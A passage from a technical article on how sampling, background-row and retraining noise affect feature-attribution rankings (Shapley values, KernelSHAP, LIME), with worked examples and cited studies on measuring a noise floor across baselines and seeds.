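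For $f=x_1+3x_2x_3$ at the input $(1,1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, the exact Shapley scores are 1, 1.5 and 1.5, so $x_2$ and $x_3$ are the top two features. In each randomly sampled feature order, whichever of $x_2$ and $x_3$ comes later gets 3 and the other gets 0, so each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 per order. With 10 orders, the standard error is 0.47, about the size of the 0.5 gap to $x_1$, and $x_1$ wrongly enters the top two in 34% of runs. With 40 orders, this happens in about 4% of runs.

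If the baseline moves to $(0,0,1)$, the third feature no longer changes, $x_2$ contributes 3 in every order, and the sampling error disappears. Sampling error can therefore depend on the baseline, so a noise floor measured under one baseline may be wrong for another.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP gets the same scores from a regression. It looks for the additive model that best predicts the coalition values:

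$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<d}w(S)\Big(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{j\in S}\phi_j\Big)^2,\qquad w(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)},$$

under the constraint that the scores add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. If the sum includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. In practice the software evaluates a sample. It can draw a size $\ell$ with probability proportional to $1/(\ell(d-\ell))$ and then pick a random coalition of that size. These probabilities already contain the weights, so an unweighted regression on the draws is enough.

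The widely used implementation mixes sampling with enumeration. Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping Up SHAP*, describe its behavior with 15 features and a budget of 1,200 coalitions. It takes all 30 coalitions with one feature present or one absent, then all 210 with two present or two absent, and draws the remaining 960 at random from the other 32,526. If the budget exceeds the $2^d-2$ possible coalitions of $d$ features, the implementation evaluates all of them, as *RelShap* (2026) notes, and no error from sampling coalitions remains.

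There are two practical ways to get a standard error. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, derive a formula for independent draws. Write each sampled coalition as a row $z$ of ones and zeros, after using the constraint to eliminate one feature, and let $r$ be its residual in the regression. The covariance of the scores is then approximately

$$\frac1n J^{-1}IJ^{-1},\qquad J=\mathbb E[zz^\top],\quad I=\mathbb E[r^2zz^\top].$$

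Both averages come from the coalitions already evaluated. In a four-feature test, the formula closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates, even with only 256 draws per estimate.

Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, compute several independent estimates from batches of $m$ coalitions each, then multiply the covariance of these estimates by $m/n$ to get the covariance for a run of $n$ coalitions. If estimates from batches of 200 coalitions have a standard deviation of 0.10, a run of 4,000 has a standard error of $0.10\sqrt{200/4000}=0.022$. Covert and Lee suggest stopping when the largest standard error is below, say, 1% of the distance between the highest and lowest scores. This rule is sensible for a bar chart, but it can stop too early for a top-k claim, because the gap between places $k$ and $k+1$ may be smaller than 1% of the range.

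KernelSHAP also has a small bias in finite samples, but in Covert and Lee's experiments nearly all of the error was variance. Both methods assume independent draws and overstate the error when the software avoids repeating coalitions. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation* (2026) instead treats the coalitions as a finite population, so the variance falls to zero once the sample includes every coalition.

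*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for both weighted-average and regression estimators, the leading part of the mean squared error is the variance of a weighted residual divided by the number of sampled coalitions. The residual is the difference between $v(S)$ and the simpler function that the estimator explicitly or implicitly uses to approximate it. For KernelSHAP that function is additive, so strong interactions between features make its scores noisy.

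### Paired coalitions

Evaluating each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features, reduces this noise with little extra computation. The equivalent in permutation sampling is to run each feature order forwards and backwards.

In the example above, the coalition $\{x_2\}$ has value 0, which gives an estimate of 0 for the score of $x_2$. Its complement $\{x_1,x_3\}$ has value 1 out of a total of 4, which gives an estimate of $4-1=3$. The regression averages the two estimates and gets 1.5, the exact score. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this averaging is exact whenever $v$ has no interactions among more than two features. One order and its reverse then give exact scores, as do any $d-1$ linearly independent coalitions with their complements.

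*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason why sampling coalitions in complementary pairs reduces noise. Any $v$ splits into an odd part, $\tfrac12[v(S)-v(S^c)]$, and an even part, $\tfrac12[v(S)+v(S^c)]$, where $S^c$ is the complement of $S$. The even part has the same value on a coalition and its complement, so adding feature $i$ to $S$ changes it by exactly the opposite of what adding $i$ to the complement of $S\cup\{i\}$ does. The Shapley formula gives both changes the same weight, so they cancel. The even part therefore contributes nothing to the scores, but it adds noise to sampled estimates, and pairing removes that noise.

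How much this helps depends on the size of the even part. The table gives the variance of the estimated score of $x_2$ for three small functions, again with a baseline of zeros and an input of ones. The estimates in both columns use two orders and require the same amount of computation.

| Function of three features | Two independent orders | One order and its reverse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1+3x_2x_3$ | 1.125 | 0 |
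| $x_1x_2x_3$ | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 1 if at least two features are on, else 0 | 0.111 | 0.222 |

In the last row, pairing doubles the variance. The even part of this function is constant, so pairing has nothing to remove. A feature gets credit only when it comes second of three, and it is still second when the order is reversed, so the backward pass repeats the forward one.

Such cases seem to be rare in practice. Covert and Lee compared the number of samples needed for the same accuracy on four datasets. Unpaired KernelSHAP needed between 2.5 and 13.7 times as many as the paired version, about 9 times on average. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), which averages 100 runs per setting, unpaired KernelSHAP had the largest error in every setting. Fumagalli and colleagues also found pairing better on every dataset they tried, though they warn that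 it halves the number of independent observations and has no guarantee of winning. (Mayer and Wüthrich do prove that pairing never increases the large-sample variance of KernelSHAP, but they compare $n$ pairs with $n$ single coalitions, so the paired version uses twice as many evaluations.)

Neither paired method is better for every purpose. In a ten-feature test by Mayer and Wüthrich, a pair of orders gave smaller errors than a pair of coalitions but required about ten times as many evaluations, and KernelSHAP was more accurate per evaluation. In another test, features 1 and 2 did not interact with features 3, 4 and 5. A single order and its reverse gave exact scores for features 1 and 2, but gave feature 4 a score of 1.48 instead of 0.60. This error moved feature 4 from fourth place to second. Standard errors can thus differ widely between features in the same run.

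Pairing has also led to better estimators. Fumagalli and colleagues' OddSHAP adds only interactions from the odd part to the regression. On a 30-feature cancer dataset with 2,281 coalitions, its mean squared error was $4.2\times10^{-6}$, compared with $3.2\times10^{-5}$ for an improved version of KernelSHAP and $1.1\times10^{-4}$ for permutation sampling.

### Error from the background rows

When the baseline is a reference distribution, even a single $v(S)$ is an estimate. The software fills in the absent features from each of $B$ background rows and averages the outputs. It uses the same $B$ rows for every coalition, so an unrepresentative sample of rows affects all coalitions, and sampling more coalitions does not average out the resulting error.

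For $M$ independent draws of coalitions or orders, the variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\phi_i)\approx\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{coal}}}{M}.$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{rows}}$ is the variance of the exact score when a single random row serves as the baseline, and $\sigma^2_{\text{coal}}$ is the variance of one coalition draw for a given background. Increasing $M$ reduces only the second term.

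With a linear model, only the first term remains, because KernelSHAP recovers the scores exactly from a handful of coalitions. The score of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\bar z_i)$, where $\bar z_i$ is the mean of that feature over the background rows. Suppose two independent features have coefficients of 1, standard deviations of 1 and exact scores of 0.50 and 0.40. With 100 rows, each score has a standard error of 0.10 and the gap between them has a standard error of 0.14, so about 24% of background samples put the features in the wrong order. Evaluating more coalitions would not change that figure, but using 1,000 rows would reduce it to about 1%.

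Rerunning the software with new rows and new coalitions measures the sum of the two terms. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (Jia and Pei, 2026) shows this for a related problem, where hospitals sell random batches of patient records and the Shapley value sets each hospital's payment. The variance of the payments between batches is an unbiased measure of the data's effect only if the Shapley values for each batch are exact. Otherwise it also includes the error from sampling the orders in which hospitals are added. When there are few features, as in the three datasets with at most ten that Hwang and colleagues used, an analyst can isolate the row error by evaluating every coalition.

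Another option is to draw a new background row for every order. The pairs of order and row are then independent of each other, so a single standard error, $s_i/\sqrt n$, covers the sampling of both coalitions and rows. Covert and Lee did something similar to explain a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. They drew a new data point with each coalition, which was far faster than averaging over the full dataset each time.

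### When new rows count as noise

Variation between background samples counts as noise only if the attribution is meant to be relative to the distribution they were drawn from. If a lender says that income mattered most "compared with our typical applicants", the error from sampling particular rows (the row error) is part of the noise floor. If the lender publishes a fixed file of 100 applicants as the reference, there is no row error, and switching to another file changes the baseline. Even the full training set is a sample if the claim is about the population it came from, though the row error is then small.

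K-means compression of the reference data doesn't change a linear model's exact scores, because the weighted cluster centres have the same mean as the data, but it can change a nonlinear model's scores enough to alter the ranking. Take $f=x_1^2+0.6x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, and let both features be $-1$ or $1$ with equal probability in the reference distribution. The average of $x_1^2$ is 1, so the exact scores are 0 and 0.6. Compressing the distribution to its centre, $(0,0)$, gives scores of 1 and 0.6, which reverses the order.

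An analyst who compares two compressed backgrounds can claim a difference between the original groups only after checking the scores against those computed with random rows or the full data.

### The intensive-care study

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured row error early and in detail in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*. At the time, the SHAP documentation suggested 100 random background rows, and other researchers were using different numbers. Yuan and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict deaths in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care admissions to a Boston hospital. They drew 100 background samples at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 rows and explained the predictions for 13,476 patients with each sample. They used DeepExplainer, a fast approximation for neural networks that does not sample coalitions, so only the rows varied.

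The variance of the absolute scores, summed over 21 variables, was about 13 times smaller with 1,000 rows than with 100, compared with the factor of ten expected in theory. It halved between 500 and 1,000 rows, as expected.

The rankings improved more slowly. Yuan and colleagues ranked the variables by their total absolute score over all patients, split each ranking into four quarters of about five variables, and compared every pair of rankings from the same sample size. The Jaccard index shows whether a quarter contained the same variables in both rankings. The stricter BLEU score, from machine translation, shows whether neighbouring variables also stayed adjacent and in the same order.

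| Measure | Rows | Top quarter | Second | Third | Bottom quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaccard | 100 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Jaccard | 500 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Jaccard | 1,000 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| BLEU | 100 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.62 |
| BLEU | 500 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| BLEU | 1,000 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

Both measures are U-shaped, with the most and least important variables more stable than those in between. Yuan and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more reliable at the ends of the ranking. This is probably true, but dividing the ranking into quarters exaggerates the pattern. Variables can leave the top quarter only by moving down, while those in the second quarter can leave in either direction. Some U-shape would appear even if all neighbouring variables were equally likely to swap.

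The figures are also for a ranking across the whole model, which sums scores over thousands of patients. A ranking for a single patient may well be less stable because it lacks that averaging.

### Errors from fitting

KernelSHAP's basic regression has an exact solution, so fitting adds almost no error. Problems can arise if the sample contains too few distinct coalitions to determine all the scores, or if the software enforces the constraint on the scores' total through very large weights, a method Fumagalli and colleagues call numerically unstable.

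Penalties have a larger effect on rankings. To keep explanations short, many tools add an $\ell_1$ penalty, which grows with the absolute size of each coefficient and sets small ones to exactly zero. In the simplest case, it moves every score towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. With a penalty of 0.27, scores of 0.50, 0.35, 0.28, 0.26 and 0.05 become 0.23, 0.08, 0.01, 0 and 0. If sampling error swaps the third and fourth scores, the fourth feature replaces the third in the explanation. Kelodjou and colleagues saw this in a classifier of dried beans, where three runs with identical settings selected different sets of four features.

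The zeros also create ties. Software often lists tied features in the order of the data columns, so a top-4 set from the example would contain whichever of the two zero-scored features comes first in the table. Two baselines could then agree on the fourth feature because of the column order. It is safer to use a $k$ no larger than the number of non-zero scores, or to turn the penalty off.

Choosing the coalitions by a fixed rule removes the variation between runs but leaves an error behind. Kelodjou and colleagues proposed filling the coalition sizes in order, starting with the smallest and largest, and stopping only when a size is complete. Every run then returns the same explanation. Using only the coalitions with one feature present or one absent, they compared the result with exact Shapley values. For a random forest trained on credit-card data, the average Kendall correlation was 0.64,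 meaning that about 18% of feature pairs were in the wrong order. (On several other models it was above 0.9.)

LIME, another popular method, creates many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. Because the copies are random, the scores contain Monte Carlo error. Kelodjou and colleagues cite two indexes for measuring it, one for changes in the selected features and one for changes in their coefficients.

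As the number of copies grows, LIME converges to a target that depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For $f=x_1^3+0.3x_2$ at $(0,0)$, with copies spread evenly between $-h$ and $h$ in each direction, the best linear fit gives $x_1$ a coefficient of $0.6h^2$ and $x_2$ a coefficient of 0.3. The coefficient of $x_1$ is 0.6 for $h=1$ and 0.15 for $h=0.5$, so $x_1$ ranks first in the wide neighbourhood and $x_2$ in the narrow one, and both rankings are exact. An analyst comparing baselines should therefore keep the neighbourhood the same.

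Some tools train a neural network to predict attribution scores, after which each explanation takes little compute. The trained network always returns the same scores for the same input, so repeated runs don't reveal its errors. Retraining it with another seed shows how much of the error is random. Errors that all the trained versions share can be found by comparing their scores with a slower, more accurate estimate on a few inputs. If each baseline has its own network, a difference between their rankings may come from the training rather than the baselines.

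Other methods optimise a mask, a set of features that keeps the output high when all others are hidden. The search can stop at different masks from different starting points, and more computing time does not always help. For $f=\max(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of zeros, keeping either feature alone preserves the output. Both masks are optimal, so the starting point determines which one the search returns. When two runs return different masks, a clear difference in their final objective values means that at least one search stopped too early, while equal values suggest a tie.

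Methods that search for a baseline need more care because each search may end at a different baseline, which would change the attributions being estimated. Saving the baselines and rerunning the estimator on each one separates estimation error from the effect of the search.

### Retraining the model

All these errors concern a fixed model. Retraining the explained model produces a new $f$ with new target values, even if the data and accuracy stay the same. When features are strongly correlated, two equally good models can rely on different features.

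Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared the two kinds of variation on a dataset of 569 breast tumours. They first ran KernelSHAP 20 times on one neural network, using different background rows each time. Then they trained 20 networks with different seeds and explained each. The dataset's 30 features form 435 pairs, and the researchers counted a pair as unstable if more than 10% of runs ranked its two features in the less common order.

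| What varied | Unstable pairs of 435 | Average share of runs in the minority order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background, 50 rows | 47 (11%) | 0.03 |
| Background, 200 rows | 18 (4%) | 0.02 |
| The trained network | 380 (87%) | 0.28 |

Caraker and colleagues conclude that model variation outweighs KernelSHAP noise by about eight to one. The evidence that model variation is larger is convincing, but the ratio is rough because it compares counts of pairs that cross a threshold, and the retrained networks' rankings also contain KernelSHAP noise. The researchers also note that their seeds changed the split between training and test data, so the networks were explained on different cases. When they held the test set fixed in a similar experiment with boosted decision trees, unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102. The dataset is also small, and Hwang and colleagues found that on larger datasets the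 explainer tends to cause more disagreement than the model.

Only the first two rows of the table are relevant to a baseline comparison. Retraining the network between baselines adds the variation in the third row, which could easily hide a baseline effect or be mistaken for one. Loading the same saved weights for every run avoids this problem.

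## Repeated runs: measuring the noise floor and the baseline effect together

Two baselines with identical target values can still produce different top-k sets because each ranking contains its own estimation error. An overlap below 1 is therefore normal even when the baseline has no effect. A fair test compares the overlap across baselines with the overlap between runs that use the same baseline, so an analyst needs several runs with each baseline.

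### Overlap from noise alone

In the invented credit model, credit history (0.30) leads savings (0.25) by 0.05 for third place under the zero baseline. Suppose the error in that gap has a standard deviation of 0.05 per run, and no other features change places. Savings then takes third place in 16% of runs, and two runs have different features in third place 27% of the time. When they differ, their top-3 overlap is 2/3, so the average overlap between runs is 0.91. The average would also be 0.91 between a run with the zero baseline and a run with another baseline that has the same target values.

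Under the mean baseline the exact gap is −0.05, so savings belongs in third place. With the same noise, one run from each baseline will have different features in third place 73% of the time, and the average overlap is 0.76. The drop in average overlap from 0.91 to 0.76 is the evidence for a baseline effect. One run per baseline isn't enough to show the effect, because an overlap of 2/3 occurs in 27% of pairs even without one.

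Real noise can be far worse. Hwang and colleagues found the 49% rate of top-3 disagreement on consumer loans by explaining each applicant five times, using a neural network and 100 background rows. The leading feature differed in 43% of run pairs. With 1,600 background rows, the top-3 rate fell to 19%. They also found that the five runs did not all agree on the leading feature for 68% of applicants. That share can only grow as runs are added, so the pairwise rate is better for comparing experiments with different numbers of runs.

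Noise also varies widely between inputs. For one rejected applicant in Hwang and colleagues' smaller credit dataset, no feature reached the top three in more than three of five runs, and credit history ranked anywhere from third to eleventh. The median applicant had three features that reached the top three in at least four runs. A noise floor averaged over the dataset would badly understate the noise in the rejected applicant's rankings.

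### The crossed design

In a crossed design, the analyst runs every seed under every baseline. Three baselines and five seeds make 15 runs, which fit in a table with one column per baseline and one row per seed. Runs in the same column differ only in their seed, so their spread measures the noise floor for that baseline. The column averages differ because of both the baselines and the noise that remains after averaging five runs.

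The model weights, input, output under study and computing budget stay fixed across runs. For methods that satisfy completeness, the scores plus the baseline's output should add up to the same prediction in every run, which provides a check that the model has not changed. When Hwang and colleagues checked some of their neural-network results this way, separately produced runs differed by as much as 0.22 in predicted probability, so they did not attribute the differences between those explanations to the background alone.

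Choosing the seeds in advance stops an analyst from dropping an inconvenient run. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), which compares two designs for a learning agent, fixed 30 seeds in a plan file before the first run and trained both designs with every seed.

Many studies contain only half of this design. In *Towards Explainable Deep Learning for Credit Lending*, Modarres, Louie and colleagues (2018) explained credit decisions with many baselines and reported how much the scores varied. For integrated gradients, the standard deviation was 0.002 with random baselines and 0.001 with baselines on the model's decision boundary. They concluded that the method is sensitive to the baseline. This is surely right, but the standard deviations may also include integration error, which reruns would not have revealed.

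*Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2026) measures the noise at one baseline. It uses Shapley values to divide a language model's choice between two flights among the words of the prompt, with an underscore replacing each absent word. Its intervals come from 1,000 random orders and cover only the error from sampling those orders. In one model, prices and travel times received 19.1% of the total absolute credit. Changing the placeholder or the output scale moved that share to between 16.4% and 24.6%. An interval computed only with underscores cannot account for this variation, however many orders the analyst samples.

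### Subtracting the noise

Suppose each of several baselines has $R$ runs with independent seeds. A feature's average score under one baseline equals its target value plus the average error of $R$ runs, which has variance $\sigma^2_{\text{run}}/R$. The averages therefore vary between baselines for two reasons, and subtracting the noise leaves an estimate of the variance due to the baselines:

$$\hat\sigma^2_{\text{base}}=s^2_{\text{means}}-\frac{s^2_{\text{run}}}{R}.$$

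Here $s^2_{\text{means}}$ is the variance of the baseline averages and $s^2_{\text{run}}$ is the variance between runs under the same baseline.

A feature might have average scores of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 under three baselines, with five runs per baseline and a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs. The variance of the averages is $(0.04^2+0+0.04^2)/2=0.0016$. Noise contributes $0.05^2/5=0.0005$, which leaves 0.0011, or a standard deviation of 0.033 between baselines. With one run per baseline, the expected variance would be $0.0011+0.0025=0.0036$, and more than two thirds of it would be noise.

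Without the subtraction, every feature looks sensitive to the baseline. With five runs per baseline and no baseline effect, the variance of the baseline averages is still about a fifth of the variance between runs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes the same problem in a study that trained four variants of a model with three seeds each. The share of variance between variants is above zero even when the data are pure noise.

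Three baselines give only a rough estimate. If all three had the same target value and the errors were normally distributed, averages at least as spread out as 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 would occur about 8% of the time. The estimate can also be negative, which means that noise is enough to explain the observed spread. This happens in about 60% of such experiments when there is no effect. An analyst who averages the estimates over many features should keep the negative ones, because replacing them with zero would bias the average upwards.

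The subtraction removes only errors that vary between runs, so deterministic integration error stays in the estimate.

### Movement relative to other features

Scores can vary a lot between baselines without changing the ranking. Suppose income has average scores of 0.30, 0.34 and 0.38 under three baselines, and debt has 0.27, 0.31 and 0.35. Both features' scores change with the baseline, but income always leads by 0.03. If debt instead scores 0.34 under all three, the ranking reverses between the first baseline, where income is 0.04 behind, and the third, where it is 0.04 ahead, even though income's scores are the same as before.

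Shifts that affect every feature are common because the scores must add up to $f(x)-f(x')$. If a new baseline lowers $f(x')$ by 0.5 and ten features share the difference equally, each score rises by 0.05 and the order of the signed scores stays the same. The order by absolute size can still change. Adding 0.10 to scores of 0.30 and −0.35 gives 0.40 and −0.25, so the two features swap ranks.

The variance calculation is therefore more useful for gaps than for single scores. The analyst computes the gap within each run, using absolute values if the ranking does, and then applies the formula to the gaps. For a top-k claim, the relevant gaps are again those at the boundary of the set.

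### Shared draws

Using the same random draws under every baseline can make a small difference between baselines much easier to detect. The invented figures below show the gap between credit history and savings in five runs under each of two baselines. Within each row, both baselines use the same random feature orders.

| Seed | Zero baseline | Typical applicant | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
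| 1 | 0.09 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| 2 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.02 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.02 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Mean | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Standard deviation | 0.054 | 0.046 | 0.020 |

Draws that favour credit history under one baseline also tend to favour it under the other, so much of the error cancels in the last column. For $R$ shared seeds, the variance of the average difference is

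$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2}{R},$$

where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the standard deviations under the two baselines and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Here $\rho$ is 0.93 and the standard error is 0.009. With independent seeds $\rho$ would be zero and the standard error 0.032. The 95% interval for the change in the gap is −0.055 to −0.005 with shared draws, compared with about −0.10 to 0.04 without them. The baseline has clearly reduced credit history's lead, but the average gap is still positive under both baselines, so there is no evidence of a change in order.

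Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, applied the same formula to a simulated economy with and without a universal basic income. With 22 shared seeds, the estimated effect on wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, was −0.039. The 95% interval was −0.052 to −0.027, but treating the same runs as independent widened it to −0.097 to 0.018. When the two variances are equal, matching the precision of shared seeds takes $1/(1-\rho)$ times as many independent runs, or ten times as many at a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$.

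Sharing random path points helps less when the noise differs greatly between baselines. In the earlier two-feature example of integration error, sharing points makes the errors in the gaps for baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ perfectly correlated. But it reduces the variance of the difference by only 47%, because the standard deviation per point is 1.15 for one baseline and 0.29 for the other.

Sharing switching orders between baselines can also make the comparison noisier. For $f=x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, the table gives the score of $x_2$ minus the score of $x_1$ for each switching order, with the baselines $(0,0)$ and $(0,2)$.

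| Order | Baseline (0, 0) | Baseline (0, 2) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The correlation is −1, so sharing the order doubles the variance of the difference from 2 to 4. The correlation is negative because $x_2$ rises to its actual value from one baseline and falls to it from the other, which reverses the sign of its interaction with $x_1$. Sharma also notes that pairing increases the variance of the difference when the correlation is negative.

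Adding the variances of the two baseline columns gives the variance that their difference would have had with independent runs, and the difference column gives the variance with sharing. Comparing the two seems to be enough to measure the gain from sharing, although *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013), which covers the method under its older name of common random numbers, repeats a warning that only a second set of runs without sharing can measure it.

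Analysts can share feature orders, coalitions and path points across baselines, because these do not depend on the baseline. Background rows are harder to share. If one reference distribution consists of approved applicants and the other of rejected ones, row 17 in one file is unrelated to row 17 in the other, so the errors from choosing rows are independent.

Setting the same seed does not always give every baseline the same draws. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed had no effect on KernelSHAP's choice of coalitions when the software sampled only some of them. A simple test is to run one baseline twice with the same seed and check that the scores match exactly. Saving the list of coalitions or orders and reusing it for every baseline is safer.

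Shared draws also change the variance formula. An error that raises a score equally under every baseline does not spread the averages apart, so subtracting $s^2_{\text{run}}/R$ removes too much. The subtracted term should use only the variation left after removing both the baseline averages and the seed averages from the table. If the errors in the three-baseline example had a correlation of 0.9, the noise term would fall from 0.0005 to 0.00005, and the estimate would rise from 0.0011 to 0.00155. *Memory or a Clock?* similarly estimates the differences between seeds separately from the variation in each seed's results across test maps.

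### Real effects below the noise floor

An effect measured with shared draws can be real even if it is smaller than the noise floor. In the table of five seeds, the median absolute difference between the baselines is 0.02, while the ten pairs of runs under the zero baseline differ by a median of 0.065. The ratio is about 0.3, so an analyst may conclude that the baseline had no effect, even though the gap shrank with every seed.

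If each run's error has standard deviation $\sigma$, the difference between two seeds has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. The difference between two baselines with shared draws has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. When $\rho = 0.93$, the second standard deviation is about a quarter of the first.

Top-k overlap has the same problem. In the table, runs that differ only in seed have different top-3 sets in four of ten pairs for the zero baseline and six of ten for the typical applicant. Runs that differ in both baseline and seed have different sets in 10 of 20 pairs, the same overall rate, so here the overlap does not show the baseline effect that the gaps do. Comparing the two baselines at the same seed is less fair. Their sets differ only for seed 2, one comparison in five, which makes it look as if changing the baseline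 disturbs the ranking less than rerunning the software does.

Shared seeds cannot provide a noise floor, because two runs with the same seed and baseline are identical. The analyst can either use different seeds in both comparisons or judge the shared-seed difference by its own variation across seeds, as the interval above does. An effect well above the different-seed floor is still good evidence, because that floor overstates the noise when the correlation is positive.

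### Patel's study of census data

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, compared changes in attributions with a measured noise floor. The study used the Adult dataset, an extract from the 1994 US census, and a random forest that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest once and confirmed at the end that none of its trees had changed. A wrapper replaced each age with the midpoint of its age range before passing it to the forest. The six versions of the wrapper used three, five or ten ranges, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

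Patel explained predictions for the same 120 people under every version. KernelSHAP used 1,500 coalitions, 40 background rows and three repeats, and LIME used 5,000 altered copies of each person's data and five repeats. Patel switched off KernelSHAP's $\ell_1$ penalty because it could have created ties at zero, and LIME's default grouping of numerical features because it would have put age into ranges even in the unchanged condition.

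The noise floor is the median change in the age score when the explainer runs again with a new seed and the original ages. Each ratio in the table is a method's change divided by that method's noise floor. The raw changes are not comparable between methods, because KernelSHAP's scores are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes.

| Age ranges | KernelSHAP change | Ratio to floor | LIME change | Ratio to floor |
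| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |
| Noise floor | 0.00036 | | 0.00226 | |

KernelSHAP exceeded its noise floor in all six conditions and LIME exceeded its own in two. All eight results remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. The LIME count depends on how the scores are scaled. When Patel divided each score by the person's total absolute score, only the version with three equal-width ranges exceeded LIME's floor.

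The KernelSHAP result is strong because the comparison was biased against it. Patel used the same draws for the original and altered ages but different draws for the floor, so the floor overstates the noise in the effect. The largest effect was also almost identical across the three repeats, at 0.0517, 0.0516 and 0.0516 of the total absolute score. However, the floor appears to include only the noise from sampling coalitions, with the same 40 background rows used in every repeat. If the intended reference were the whole training set, the floor would be higher and the ratios lower.

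For the same reason, LIME's four other results do not show that the age ranges had no effect. Patel makes this point and concludes only that LIME's changes were small compared with its variation between runs. That is still useful to someone comparing two ordinary LIME explanations with different seeds, because they could not tell such a change from noise. Finding out whether the age ranges had an effect would require testing the signed shared-seed differences against zero.

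The rankings hardly changed. For KernelSHAP, the median Spearman correlation between the original and altered rankings was between 0.979 and 1.000, compared with 0.997 between repeats. The median top-3 overlap was 1.00 in every condition. Patel calls this a null result for rankings and says the top never moves. That is slightly too strong, because a median overlap of 1.00 allows the top three to change in almost half of the comparisons. With three equal-width ranges, age itself moved by at least one place for 80% of people, although many of those moves may have been lower down the list.

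LIME's rankings had a correlation of at least 0.986 between the original and altered ages, but only 0.944 between repeated runs. The first correlation is higher because those pairs shared the same random copies and the repeated runs did not, not because grouping the ages made LIME more stable.

### Why it is only partly a baseline change

Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, putting the wrapper around the model is equivalent to altering the data instead. Write $q$ for the function that replaces an age with its midpoint, $x$ for the person and $Z$ for the background rows. KernelSHAP builds each test case by taking some features from $x$ and the rest from a row of $Z$. Since $q$ changes only age, applying it after this mixing gives the same result as applying it to $x$ and $Z$ beforehand. The explanation of the wrapped model is therefore the same as that of the original model for the input $q(x)$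 and the background $q(Z)$. This equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because LIME draws its copies from the original ages.

The study therefore changed the baseline and the input together. In a linear model, where the age score is $\beta$ times the difference between the person's age and the background average, most of the change could come from the input. With three equal-width ranges, everyone under 41.3 is assigned an age of 29.2, so a 41-year-old's age falls by 11.8 years. In the background, some ages rise and others fall, so the average moves less. If the average rises by one year, the difference falls by 12.8 years, and the baseline accounts for only one of those years.

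Patel's results also suggest that the input affects the KernelSHAP age score. The score tended to change more when the person's predicted probability changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76 depending on the condition. Changing the ages in the 40 background rows but not the person's own age would isolate the baseline effect.

### An analogy from outside attribution

*Beyond Correctness* (Sheem, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study of table classification, offers a useful comparison, although it measures prediction accuracy and not attribution scores. It tests how much a language model that reads table rows as text benefits from meaningful column names, by comparing its accuracy under the real names with its accuracy under labels such as "feature_001". Because these labels can be assigned to the columns in many ways, the study tries 24 assignments on each of nine datasets. Each assignment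 acts as a reference, much like a baseline, and the noise comes from the limited number of test rows instead of from random seeds.

All 24 comparisons use the same test rows and the same results for the real names, so their errors are correlated. Let $\hat u$ be the list of 24 estimated benefits and $\hat\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of their errors, which Sheem and colleagues estimated by resampling the test rows. The observed variance and the part due to noise are

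$$V_{\text{obs}}=\frac{\hat u^\top P\hat u}{24},\qquad V_{\text{noise}}=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(P\hat\Sigma)}{24},\qquad P=I-\tfrac1{24}\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top .$$

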